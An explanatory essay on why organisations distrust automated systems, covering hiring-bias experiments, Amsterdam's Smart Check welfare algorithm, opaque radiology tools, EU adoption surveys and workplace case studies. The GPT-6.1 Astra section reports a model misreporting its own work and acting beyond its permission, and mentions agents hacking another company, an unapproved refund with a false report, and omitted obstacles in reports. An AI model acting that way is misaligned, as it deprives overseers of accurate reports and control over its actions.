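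Participants initially trusted the automated system less than the colleague, though they rated its integrity higher. The male-dominated shortlists then reduced their trust in the system less than their trust in the colleague. This was partly because trust in the system started lower, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the colleague ended up rated less trustworthy than the system. After the apology, trust in the colleague recovered more than trust in the system.

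The acceptance rates look very different.

| Share of shortlists accepted | Human colleague | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 to 4 | 73% | 69% |
| Rounds 5 to 8 (mainly men) | 27% | 28% |
| Rounds 9 to 12 (after the apology) | 73% | 69% |

The biased shortlists reduced acceptance by almost the same amount whoever had drawn them up, even though they reduced trust by different amounts. This is probably because participants could see the applicants' photographs, so they could judge a list of men for themselves and reject it whether or not they trusted its source. Trust would matter more to a manager who sees only the system's top ten of 5,000 applicants and doesn't know who it left out.

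The apology's effect is also uncertain. The shortlists became balanced again in round nine, so participants saw the apology and the better lists at almost the same time, and acceptance might have recovered just as well without an apology. For the automated system, acceptance after the apology was 74% among participants who had read a warning at the start that the system could make mistakes, compared with 62% among those who had not. This might mean people forgive a system more readily if they never expected it to be perfect. But Langer and colleagues had excluded many participants, including 44 who misremembered whether they had read the warning, and most of the warning's effects on trust were no longer statistically significant when they included all the excluded participants.

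Langer and colleagues suggest that people may react less negatively to biased software than to a biased colleague because they see less intent to discriminate in software. This may also explain why their result differs from Kox and colleagues'. The robot guide told the students that it had knowingly chosen the dangerous route, so they didn't have to guess at its reasons. The hiring participants heard no reason for the imbalance while it lasted, and may have assumed a neutral one when the decisions came from a computer. If so, people judge machines more leniently only while the cause is unclear. The two experiments differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

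Langer and colleagues warn that managers may be less likely to believe there is a problem when biased results come from a system. Organisations shouldn't give software this benefit of the doubt, because a biased system applies the same bias to every applicant for as long as the company uses it, while a prejudiced recruiter may affect a few hundred applicants and might be fairer on some days than others. The theory about integrity therefore applies only partly to machines. People do react differently to a machine's choice and a machine's error, but they may be slow to see a biased output as a breach.

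### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had strong reasons to take bias seriously when it began designing an algorithm for welfare applications in 2019. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud with the help of an algorithm. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021.

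Amsterdam's caseworkers send suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home. In more than half of these cases, the investigators find nothing wrong. The city wanted an algorithm, Smart Check, to choose the applications instead, so that investigators would bother fewer people and find more real problems. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, leaving out gender, nationality, age and postcode. It also chose a type of model whose workings people can follow.

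The city then had to decide what would count as bias. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by Lighthouse Reports with the city's cooperation, gives figures for the original model. An applicant was "wrongly flagged" if the application did not need investigating.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
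| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last shows a bias against Dutch ones. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in this data needed investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. This difference may partly reflect prejudice, since city staff had decided which past applications were suspicious. When groups differ like this, an imperfect model can't produce equal results for them on all these measures, so whether Smart Check broke a norm depended on which measure the city adopted. The city chose the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

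The original model failed on this measure when the city tested it on recent applications. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city's data scientists nearly closed the gap by changing how much weight the model gave to different past cases. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city's public description of the tool, the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, stated that the tool treated most groups more equally than the existing process and judged applications better than staff did.

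In 2023, the city ran Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications, and neither statement held up. There were two separate problems:

- **Bias.** The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The bias by nationality had reversed. Lighthouse Reports also found a bias against parents, which the city had not looked for.
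- **Weak results.** The model flagged more people than the caseworkers' process did, when the aim was to flag fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right.

Lighthouse Reports considers the weak results easier to fix than the bias. More than half of the past cases in the training data had needed investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. A model trained on such data will flag too many people. The city could have corrected this by raising the score at which it flagged someone, but that would not have removed the bias in any obvious way.

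The evidence of bias may have been less solid than it looked. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 15% of 800 men and 18.3% of 800 women, which is 22% more. Even if it treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in 13. The measured bias also changed direction between the test and the pilot, which suggests that some of it was noise or came from a different mix of applicants. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating, which is a weaker claim than saying it was. He and others on the project wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model.

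Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot with an enormously biased algorithm. By his account, this was value-based distrust, and better accuracy would not have changed his mind. But the tool's results were also weak, so he gave up very little by dropping it. The case doesn't show that Amsterdam would have dropped a biased algorithm that saved the 2.4 million euros a year it had hoped for.

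The clearest example of value-based distrust came before any results. In March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee that represents welfare recipients and their advocates, told the city that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It also called the algorithm disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city had already removed age and several other variables in response to the committee's criticism, but the committee still opposed the experiment. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said they had distrusted the system from the start. The bias test, the outside reviews and the explainable model addressed whether Smart Check worked fairly, but the committee objected to the city scoring welfare applicants at all.

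### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, describes the model as better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had got worse in two respects on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it.

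One was deception, since the model wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done. The other was what OpenAI calls scope authorisation. The model sometimes went ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. These are the same kinds of breach as the shop agent's unapproved refund and the false report about it.

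The breaches may have been connected with the model's strengths. Jain said that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult, and described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. An agent that keeps going will finish more than one that stops at every obstacle, but some of the obstacles it gets past will be deliberate restrictions. Unless the task score penalises breaches, training an agent for a higher score can make them more frequent.

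OpenAI had measured the misconduct with separate alignment tests. The distrust was value-based, because finishing even more tasks would not have removed the reason for holding the model back.

The public account of the decision comes mostly from OpenAI, which had other reasons to appear careful. That summer, hundreds of its internal agents had hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, while working on a cybersecurity test. But holding back a capable model just before its annual developer conference put OpenAI at a commercial disadvantage, because it often launches products there and was competing with Anthropic for the same customers. This makes it more likely that the test results drove the decision.

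### A cost to weigh or a bar to use

Jain spoke of a trade-off but, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, also said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". These are two ways to treat a breach. An organisation that sees a trade-off weighs the total harm from breaches against the system's benefits, while one that sets a bar refuses to use the system until breaches fall below some limit, however large the benefits are.

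Suppose that each year Smart Check had saved Amsterdam 2.4 million euros but led to 200 more needless investigations of women than the caseworkers' process did. If the city weighed the bias against the savings, it would keep the algorithm as long as it valued the harm of each needless investigation at less than 12,000 euros. If the savings doubled, it would tolerate twice as much harm. But if the city considered the bias disqualifying, only evidence about the bias would matter, however large the savings.

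The two approaches also deal differently with uncertainty. A city that weighs harm can multiply it by the chance that the bias is real, so a 50% chance counts half as much as a certainty. A city that applies a bar may need proof that the system complies, and de Koning's remark suggests that Smart Check failed because the city lacked it. Proof can require a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that an agent breaks a rule less than once in 10,000 tasks, a company would need to watch it complete about 30,000 tasks without a breach.

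The case for a bar is strongest when the breaches harm people who don't benefit from the system. With Smart Check, the city would have kept the savings while investigators visited applicants at home. People also know what to expect when there is a bar. Patients have little reason to rely on a hospital's promise not to share their records if the hospital will share them whenever the benefit is large enough.

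However, a ban can also have drawbacks. The University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a Dutch State Commission called for the government to halt its current use of data-driven risk profiling, and suggested random sampling or full checks instead. Random checks would select every group at the same rate on average, but if only 3% of applications are fraudulent, about 97 of every 100 checks would fall on people who had committed no fraud. The city would have to check far more innocent people for each case of fraud it found than it would with effective profiling. The commission also argued that nobody had convincingly demonstrated that profiling works. If that is right, the government loses little by stopping, and weighing the benefits and harms leads to the same decision as a ban.

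A company's bar for releasing a model can allow some faults. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, nearly two months after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report on the new model, which found it similar to the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Such omissions are close to the dishonest reporting that helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI evidently didn't treat every step backwards as disqualifying. Jain's two remarks are compatible if OpenAI weighs caution against usefulness when it sets the bar, and then applies the bar to each model. Customers can't easily check this, because a company that lowered its bar to release a model on time would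 look much the same from outside.

Organisations often hold software to a standard that they don't apply to the people it would replace. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers who, according to the city's own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that the algorithm had wrongly flagged in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the project, pointed out that this was also a decision in favour of a biased process. There is some reason to be stricter with software, because a single model would have screened every application in the city, while caseworkers' prejudices vary and may partly cancel out. But this is a reason to measure bias in both, and the city made no systematic attempt to correct its caseworkers' bias. It promised a report on the subject but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

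## Distrust of decisions nobody can explain or answer for

Amsterdam's data scientists could follow how Smart Check scored an applicant, but many organisations use systems that even their builders can't follow. Researchers call these systems opaque, or black boxes. For example, a neural network that reads X-rays combines a huge number of values set during training, and hardly any of them corresponds to a reason a doctor would recognise.

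Organisations sometimes decline to rely on an opaque system even after it has proved accurate. They often say it lacks accountability, a term that covers three separate complaints: staff can't see why the system made a decision, the people affected can't contest it, and nobody knows who is liable if it was wrong.

### Three complaints about one decision

Suppose a bank's lending model rejects a bakery's loan application. The loan officer thinks the bakery's accounts look healthy and can't tell whether the model detected a problem or made a mistake. The baker suspects that the model used figures from a year when the shop was closed for repairs, but has no way to find out or to have the decision reopened. The bank's lawyers don't know whether the bank or the model's vendor would have to pay if a court found the refusal unlawful.

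The bank could resolve any one of these complaints without resolving the other two. If it switched to a scorecard that gives points for each fact, the officer would see the reason for the refusal, but the baker still couldn't appeal. An appeals panel could judge the application afresh without knowing how the model works. A contract could make the vendor pay for unlawful refusals without helping the officer or the baker learn why the application was refused.

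Opacity matters most when the officer and the model disagree. Suppose the model is right on 90% of applications and the officer on 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 26 applications in every 100. The model will be right on about 18 of these, or only 69%, and the officer on about 8. Without other information, the officer should still side with the model. But if the officer is also right on 90% of applications, each will be right in half of their disagreements, and the model's accuracy is no reason to prefer its answer. The officer needs another way to tell when the model is wrong, and seeing its reasons might help.

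The baker's complaint is different because it remains even if the model is almost always right. A model that is right 95% of the time will get about 500 of 10,000 applications wrong. Raising its accuracy to 99% would reduce that to about 100, but those applicants would be no better able to correct the mistake. A bank that has promised its customers a reason or a review may therefore have to do without the model.

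Uncertainty about liability can stop an organisation from using a system even when everyone there trusts its outputs. Suppose a clinic expects a diagnostic tool to save it 200,000 euros a year. It also expects the tool's mistakes to lead to a claim for 3 million euros about once in ten years, which averages 300,000 euros a year. The clinic gains 200,000 euros a year if the vendor pays such claims, but loses 100,000 if it has to pay them itself. If it doesn't know who would pay, it can't tell whether the tool is worth buying, even if it knows the exact error rate.

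This clinic doesn't necessarily distrust the tool, since it can be unsure who would pay for harm without expecting any. Better performance would also do more to solve its problem than the baker's. If the tool made half as many mistakes, the clinic would benefit from using it even if it paid every claim itself.

### Three radiology departments

Professionals sometimes rely on an opaque system anyway. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, compared three departments of a large American teaching hospital, each with its own AI tool. Over ten months from January 2019, they watched 40 radiologists and documented more than 1,000 diagnoses.

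All three tools were neural networks with good published results, and their output included no reasons. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's result. In each department, the two differed in most of the cases the researchers saw.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Detailed CT scans | Mammograms | One X-ray of the hand |
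| Tool's output | Circles around suspicious spots | Shapes around suspicious areas | An age in years and months |
| Radiologists' own uncertainty | High | High | Lower |
| Effect on the final diagnosis | Regularly changed it | Mostly none | Rarely changed it |

The lung radiologists investigated the disagreements. When the tool circled a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, changed the contrast, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan and looked at the patient's older scans. A white dot that continues from slice to slice is probably a blood vessel, while one that ends abruptly may be a nodule, a small growth that can be cancerous. One radiologist found that the tool had circled three spots he hadn't reported. He examined them all, accepted two and rejected the third. Lebovitz and colleagues call this behaviour "AI interrogation". The lung radiologists came to value the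 tool so much that when its results failed to load for one case, the radiologist put the case aside and phoned a technician.

The breast radiologists each read more than 100 patients' images a day and spent less than three minutes on a case. Their tool often marked areas they had already judged harmless, and they usually dismissed these marks after a brief look.

To assess bone age, radiologists compared an X-ray of a child's hand with a textbook that shows a standard X-ray for each year of age. The tool gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months, and they couldn't see how anyone would arrive at that. When they disagreed with it, they could only compare the same X-ray with the same textbook again. One radiologist judged a boy's bone age to be 8 or 9, saw that the tool put it close to 10, looked again and still thought 8 or 9. In published tests, the tool had agreed with radiologists more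 than 95% of the time about whether a child's bone age was normal. They could still have disagreed often about the age itself, because two ages a year apart can both be normal.

Since all three tools were opaque, opacity alone can't explain why only one department used its tool's results. The lung radiologists never learned why their tool had circled a spot, but they found out whether it was a nodule, which was what they needed to know. A CT scan gave them plenty of evidence for this, unlike a single X-ray of a hand. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that time pressure also mattered, as did whether a tool reduced doubts the radiologists already had.

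The study covered only one department for each diagnosis, so it can't separate these causes. Some of the breast radiologists' distrust was also about the tool's performance. One complained that it was "going to pick up everything", and a version with fewer false alarms might have been worth their time. The researchers also lacked the long-term health records needed to show whether the lung radiologists' extra work led to better diagnoses.

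A leader of AI research at the hospital thought that a tool needs no explanation as long as users can see that it performs well. But published research had found that both cancer tools detected cancer at about the same rate as radiologists, so when a radiologist and a tool disagree, the tool's overall performance doesn't show which of them is right. The loan officer who is as accurate as the model has the same problem.

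Radiology has changed a good deal since 2019, and Knowable Magazine now describes AI as a colleague that matches or exceeds doctors' performance. But in an editorial described in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), the physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar still saw a field "stuck between distrust and dependence". They proposed clearly separating the roles of AI and humans, which would presumably leave radiologists with fewer disagreements to resolve.

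Newer systems can also write out reasons for their answers. RT Medical, a Brazilian vendor, describes a study of medical readers who had help from a large language model. The model's explanations helped readers who could criticise them and harmed those who couldn't, most of all readers with little expertise who received a persuasive rationale. Confidence in their own judgement partly protected readers, so the company advises them to record a hypothesis before consulting the model.

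A vendor's summary of someone else's study is weak evidence, but the pattern fits the lung radiologists, who formed their own opinion first and knew how to test the tool's opinion. A reader who can't check an explanation is in much the same position as the bone-age radiologists, except that a well-written explanation may make the reader more likely to defer to the tool.

### Is validated accuracy enough?

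The hospital's research leader was giving a short version of an argument that philosophers have worked out for medicine. In full, it has four premises:

1. If a process usually gives correct answers, people are justified in believing its answers, even if nobody can follow how it works.
2. Tests can establish how often a system is right at a particular task, and that rate is a good guide to the case at hand.
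3. Anyone who is justified in believing an answer is justified in acting on it.
4. People can answer for what they do with a system without understanding how it works.

If all four are true, an organisation that has properly tested a system doesn't need an explanation before relying on it. Insisting on one could do harm, because a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to explain will misdiagnose more patients.

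Medical history offers a lot of support for the first premise. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), who criticise the argument, acknowledge in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that doctors used aspirin for many years before they understood it. A convincing explanation can also be wrong. Surgeons once removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because a plausible theory implied that this would stop the disease from returning, but clinical trials later showed that the theory was false.

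In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend the same premise under the name "computational reliabilism". On their account, medical staff are justified in believing the dose a chemotherapy system calculates if the system produces trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence that it does can include tests against known answers, checks that the results aren't a quirk of the model, a record of past use and expert judgement.

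Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations help much. A hospital could buy a second program that draws a heat map of the areas that led to a diagnosis, but it would then need a reason to believe the heat map, and the second program may be as opaque as the first. This is a good objection to explanations from a separate program, but it is much weaker against a model like Smart Check, which people could read directly.

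Véliz and colleagues point out that Durán and Jongsma also describe transparency as necessary for reliability, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of Durán and Jongsma's argument. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) call their approach a genuine alternative to transparency, so they probably wouldn't insist on that remark.

The staff object to the second premise, that a test result is a good guide to the case at hand. The loan officer can accept that the model is right 90% of the time and still have no idea whether its decision on the bakery is wrong.

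The rate can also change without anyone noticing. Véliz and colleagues imagine a system that correctly learns to predict severe cancer in patients from a district with a toxic factory. If the factory later closes and the extra risk disappears, the system may overestimate the danger, and surgeons may remove tumours that would never have caused harm. The mistake is hard to see because the patients recover. A doctor who knew that the system used postcodes might have considered the factory's closure.

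A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than average. The ranking was accurate because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. Some of them could have died if a hospital had used the ranking to decide who needed intensive care. The researchers preferred a less accurate model because they could see and correct how it used asthma in its predictions.

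Defenders of opaque systems can fairly reply that the network accurately predicted deaths under normal care, and that nobody had tested it for deciding on care. On this view, the remedy is to test each system for the decision people will use it to make. But somebody has to notice when the test and the decision don't match, which is easier when people can see what the model has learned.

In their reply to critics, Durán and Jongsma concede that doctors should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and to understand the input data and its quality, without having to become programmers. The lung radiologists could judge whether an output was reasonable without seeing how their tool worked. The staff's complaint therefore justifies demanding some way to check individual answers, but not necessarily an explanation. *Critical Engagement* (2025), a paper on transparency in healthcare,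 asks for more, arguing that doctors who can see how a model reached its recommendation can also use it to improve their own practice. A hospital would have to weigh that benefit against any loss of accuracy.

**The affected person's complaint** contradicts the third premise, that anyone who may believe an answer may also act on it. Durán and Jongsma reject this premise themselves. They describe a system that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately to be safe, while another waits for symptoms to avoid the side effects of antibiotics. Both doctors believe the prediction, so its accuracy can't settle which of them is right.

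Véliz and colleagues worry that an opaque system could settle such questions without the patient or doctor knowing how. If it recommends chemotherapy, they can't find out whether the recommendation assumes that the patient would accept more pain for a longer life. Durán and Jongsma blame this kind of problem on a lack of choice, not on opacity. If the system offered several treatments and the doctor explained the risks and side effects of each, the patient could choose without knowing how the system had ranked them.

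This works for patients because they have the final say about their own treatment. With the loan, the bank decides. To challenge a refusal, the baker can try to show that the bank used a wrong figure or an unfair rule, which requires knowing what the figure or rule was, or try to persuade someone to decide again from scratch.

Durán and Jongsma note that people accept explanations that human decision-makers give afterwards, so it may be unfair to expect more of software. A loan officer's stated reasons may have little to do with the real ones. But the baker can tell an officer about the repairs and ask whether that changes anything. A bank using an opaque model could offer a similar chance by showing applicants the figures it holds, correcting any mistakes and running the model again. That would help with wrong figures, though not with unfair rules.

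**The complaint about liability** concerns the fourth premise, that people can answer for decisions they make with a system they don't understand. Durán and Jongsma make a good case that they can, at least morally. Doctors use MRI scanners they can't fully explain, and remain responsible for their mistakes with them. A lung radiologist in Lebovitz and colleagues' study said that "at the end of the day, you're still responsible", but she saw this as a reason to look closely at every case whatever the tool showed. Holding doctors responsible can therefore make them less willing to rely on a system, however accurate it is.

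Moral responsibility also doesn't determine who pays compensation. A court might hold the doctor, the hospital or the vendor liable, and nobody can predict which by testing the system's accuracy. The argument doesn't address this complaint, so a hospital's lawyers could accept every premise and still advise against using the system until somebody has agreed to cover the claims.

### What firms give as their reasons

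Eight in ten business leaders surveyed by the law firm Dentons were unsure who was liable for what AI systems do or fail to do, according to Scottish Legal News' *Dentons survey reveals business leaders' unease over AI systems*. But Dentons sells legal advice, and it surveyed only a little over 200 people, in September 2021, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Lack of AI controls a worry for business leaders* (2021).

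Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, has much better data. Its 2025 survey covered about 157,000 firms with at least ten people, of which 20% used AI, according to AI World's *The real obstacle to AI in European businesses is not the technology* (2026). The survey also recorded why firms that had considered AI were not using it. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, explains the two versions of these results in circulation.

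| Reason for not using AI (EU, 2025) | Share of firms that considered AI but did not use it | Share of all firms surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of relevant expertise | 70.3% | 7.8% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 53.6% | about 5.9% |
| Data protection and privacy | 52.7% | about 5.8% |
| Cost | 38.4% | about 4.2% |
| AI not useful to the firm | 17.8% | about 2.0% |

(The approximate figures assume the same ratio between the two columns as for expertise.)

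Both versions are correct. Only about 11% of firms had considered AI but not used it, so 70% of that group is less than 8% of all firms. Roughly another 69% had neither used nor considered AI, and the survey doesn't include their reasons. The first column is more useful for understanding why firms that considered AI didn't use it, and the second for estimating how many firms across the economy a particular obstacle affects.

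Articles that leave out the denominator can seem to contradict each other. Markeviciute's *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* reports that 10.3% of firms with at least 250 people lacked expertise, while AI World gives 65.1%. The first figure is a share of all large firms, and the second is a share of large firms that considered AI but didn't use it. Markeviciute also writes that 10.5% of medium-sized firms listed a lack of expertise as the "main reason", but firms could give several reasons, so the percentages in the table's first column add up to far more than 100.

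The survey had no question about distrust, so the 54% who cited unclear legal consequences isn't a measure of process-based distrust. The German version of the results, Destatis' *Reasons against the use of artificial intelligence technologies, by employment size class* (2025), lists eight possible reasons, none of which mentions errors, unexplained decisions or doubts about the supplier. The closest is "ethical considerations". In 2024, 23% of the German firms that had considered AI but weren't using it gave this reason, while 58% cited unclear legal implications.

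A firm could cite the law for different reasons. One might expect a hiring model to reject people on grounds the firm couldn't defend in court, which would be distrust of the model. Another might think the same model works very well but not know which rules apply to it. A third might never have asked a lawyer. The answers also depend on who fills in the form. Luxembourg's version, STATEC's *Survey on the usage of information and communication technologies by enterprises* (2025), is meant mainly for the firm's IT manager, who may know little about liability and may never have to justify a decision to a rejected applicant.

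The law was also unsettled in 2025. Most of the EU's AI Act was not due to apply until August 2026, and in July 2026 the EU's institutions signed another regulation to postpone the obligations for high-risk systems. A careful firm might have waited for the final rules even if it trusted the technology.

Other firms go ahead despite the same worry. The Global Legal Post's *Companies deploying AI without 'understanding' risks and legal impacts* describes a 2026 client survey by the law firm Womble Bond Dickinson, in which 40% of those going ahead with AI were concerned about a lack of regulatory clarity. We can't tell from Eurostat's figures how common this is, because they cover only the worries of firms that decided against AI.

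## Distrust of the people behind the system

People who can't see how a system works often judge it by whoever built it, bought it or sells it. A loan officer who distrusts the bank's management may distrust its new lending model before it has scored any applicants. This source-based distrust can come from doubts about competence or intent. The officer may think the people behind the model are bad at their job, so its scores will be wrong. Or the officer may think they mean harm, in which case the scores could be correct and still hurt someone.

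Good test results could reassure people who doubt a developer's skill, if they look at them. The results do not reassure an employee who thinks management will use a system to choose whom to dismiss, because a more accurate system would make that easier.

### An analytics team and its colleagues

Ångström, Mähring and colleagues (2024), in *Amongst a Multitude of Algorithms*, traced how distrust moved between people and software at one company. Ångström's doctoral thesis, *Dancing with the Dynamic Machine* (2023), gives a longer account. The researchers followed the company, which they call GlobalTech, from May 2019 to December 2021. Its operations centre in Europe looked after equipment for about fifty customers, answering alarms and sending out technicians. An analytics team built algorithms to help, for example by predicting when equipment would fail. The analysts came from outside the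 company and knew data science but not the centre's work, while their colleagues knew the work but not data science.

Some of the distrust began with the company's strategy. In November 2018, GlobalTech announced that it would rebuild its operations around AI and automation. In a promotional video, an AI did the work of the centre's staff while the head of the business unit only approved its suggestions. Managers avoided talking about cost cuts and couldn't say which jobs would remain. One manager later said staff had realised that "no matter how well we dressed it up, their job was under threat". The analysts liked the strategy and ran workshops to promote both it and their own algorithms, so staff had good reason to associate the analysts with a plan they feared.

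The analysts also had a reputation for not understanding operations. One of them built an algorithm that warned when equipment was likely to overheat in hot weather, so that technicians could cool it down in time. The team responsible for the equipment wasn't interested, and she emailed them every warning for almost a year before they accepted the algorithm. She thought they distrusted the algorithm, but an operations manager thought they distrusted her, because she hadn't taken the time to find out what they needed. If the algorithm was the problem, the team needed to see a long run of correct warnings, but if the manager was right, she might have avoided most of the delay by spending a week with them first.

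Other distrust came from real failures. In the summer of 2019, an algorithm overestimated how long a piece of equipment could run without service, and the equipment broke down. Operations staff first suspected a colleague, then discovered that the prediction was wrong. The analysts later found that the algorithm had learned from data containing an employee's mistake.

In January 2020, managers asked the analysts why a call centre was performing badly. The analysts needed direct access to a customer's system, but the operations staff who had to arrange it did not treat it as a priority. Instead, the analysts received spreadsheets by email that were inconsistent from day to day. Managers rejected the resulting analysis as inadequate. A senior manager considered the missing data a poor excuse and said that when things are really bad, somebody can walk around with a clipboard and ask people.

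Ångström and her co-authors call this misattribution. Operations staff could see a wrong prediction and the people who had produced it, but not how their own record-keeping had affected it, so they blamed the algorithm and then the analysts. They were right that the prediction and the call centre report were bad, but wrong about the cause. This mattered because a new team of analysts with the same data would probably have failed in the same way.

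Much of the evidence for this comes from the analytics team, who got the blame. Of the 69 recorded interviews and discussions, 33 were with the analytics team, 15 with operations managers and only four with operations employees. The analysts themselves traced the failed prediction to somebody else's mistake. Operations staff might reply that checking training data for mistakes is part of an analyst's job.

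Later events suggest that trust and distrust don't transfer equally easily. When the Covid-19 pandemic sent everyone home, the centre came to depend on analytics, and the analysts began developing algorithms with a team of operations experts. Together they had built 50 by the end of 2020. Staff came to trust the algorithms more but gave the credit to the operations experts. In January 2021, a senior manager announced that the company would split up the analytics team, mainly because staff had been slow to adopt its algorithms, and gave its work to the operations experts' manager.

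Distrust of a person doesn't always extend to the software they use. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) reports an experiment in which a human expert either succeeded or failed. Among the 219 participants who read about an expert with AI support, failure lowered trust in the expert but had no detectable effect on trust in the AI, though a sample this small could easily miss a small effect. The contrast with GlobalTech still makes sense, because its analysts had made the algorithms, while the expert only had help from one. According to the research on trust transfer that Ångström reviews, people must see a link between two parties before their opinion of one affects their opinion of the other.

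### A tool that mapped expertise

Some employees at a Scandinavian software firm of about 600 people spoiled the data on purpose, whereas GlobalTech's staff had done so without realising it. Vuori, Burkhard and Pitkäranta (2026), in *It's Amazing*, studied the firm while it introduced an AI tool that used calendar entries, search terms and internal discussions to map who knew what. According to Aalto University's *Why are 80 percent of companies failing to benefit from AI?*, the firm wanted to use the map to choose teams for consulting projects, and hoped to sell the software to its customers later.

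The researchers distinguished between believing that the tool works well (cognitive trust) and feeling comfortable with it (emotional trust). Among the staff, they found all four combinations of high and low cognitive and emotional trust. The table follows Vuori's account for managers, *Four Trust Types That Make or Break AI Projects*.

| Researchers' name | Did they think the tool worked well? | Were they comfortable with it? | What they did with their data |
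|---|---|---|---|
| Full trust | Yes | Yes | Carried on as before |
| Uncomfortable trust | Yes | No | Marked calendar events as private or described them vaguely |
| Blind trust | No | Yes | Added more detail to help the tool |
| Full distrust | No | No | Opted out, or used chosen keywords to change how they appeared on the map |

"Blind trust" is an odd name for the third combination, since these employees had noticed the tool's errors and were trying to correct them. One complained that the tool didn't properly track the time they spent on different technologies.

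The employees with uncomfortable trust believed in the tool but hid from it anyway. One worried that the firm would use the data "against us" and remarked that companies want to be more efficient. These employees distrusted their employer, and a better map of who knows what would not have reduced that distrust, because a more reliable map is also more useful to a manager deciding whose job to cut.

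The firm's leaders tried to explain how they used the data, but Vuori says it didn't help. That isn't very surprising, since the explanation came from the people whose intentions the staff doubted. Weibel (2023) argues in *Smart Tech is all Around us* that technology which turns employees' behaviour into data leads them to think harder about how far they trust their employer.

Some employees distorted their data for reasons other than fear. Aalto University reports that some gave the tool information they thought would help their careers. A consultant who fills a calendar with fashionable keywords to get a better project may trust both the tool and the firm.

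### How distrust can create the errors that justify it

Whatever people's motives, their behaviour damaged the tool. Vuori and her co-authors describe a vicious cycle, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Employees fear what the firm will do with their data, so they hide or distort some of it.
2. The tool has less accurate information and puts people in the wrong place on the map or leaves them out. One interviewee noticed that some experts had disappeared.
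3. Colleagues who use the map to look for an expert get bad answers and lose confidence in it.
4. They use the tool less, and some of them stop giving it accurate data too.
5. The map gets worse, and the cycle repeats.

The firm abandoned the tool after almost two years. By then, distrust of the employer had turned into distrust based on the tool's performance, and anyone who measured its accuracy would have found enough errors to justify rejecting it.

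A cycle like this can level off before everyone hides their data. Suppose the tool correctly describes 90% of people whose data are complete, but only 40% of those who hide their data. If 60 of the 600 employees hide their data out of fear, the tool describes about 85% of the workforce correctly. Its errors then discourage others from sharing their data. If every ten employees who hide their data lead another five to do so, the total will level off at 120 and accuracy will fall to 80%. If every ten lead another eight, the total will reach 300 and accuracy will fall to 65%. If every ten lead another ten, the process will continue until everyone hides their data.

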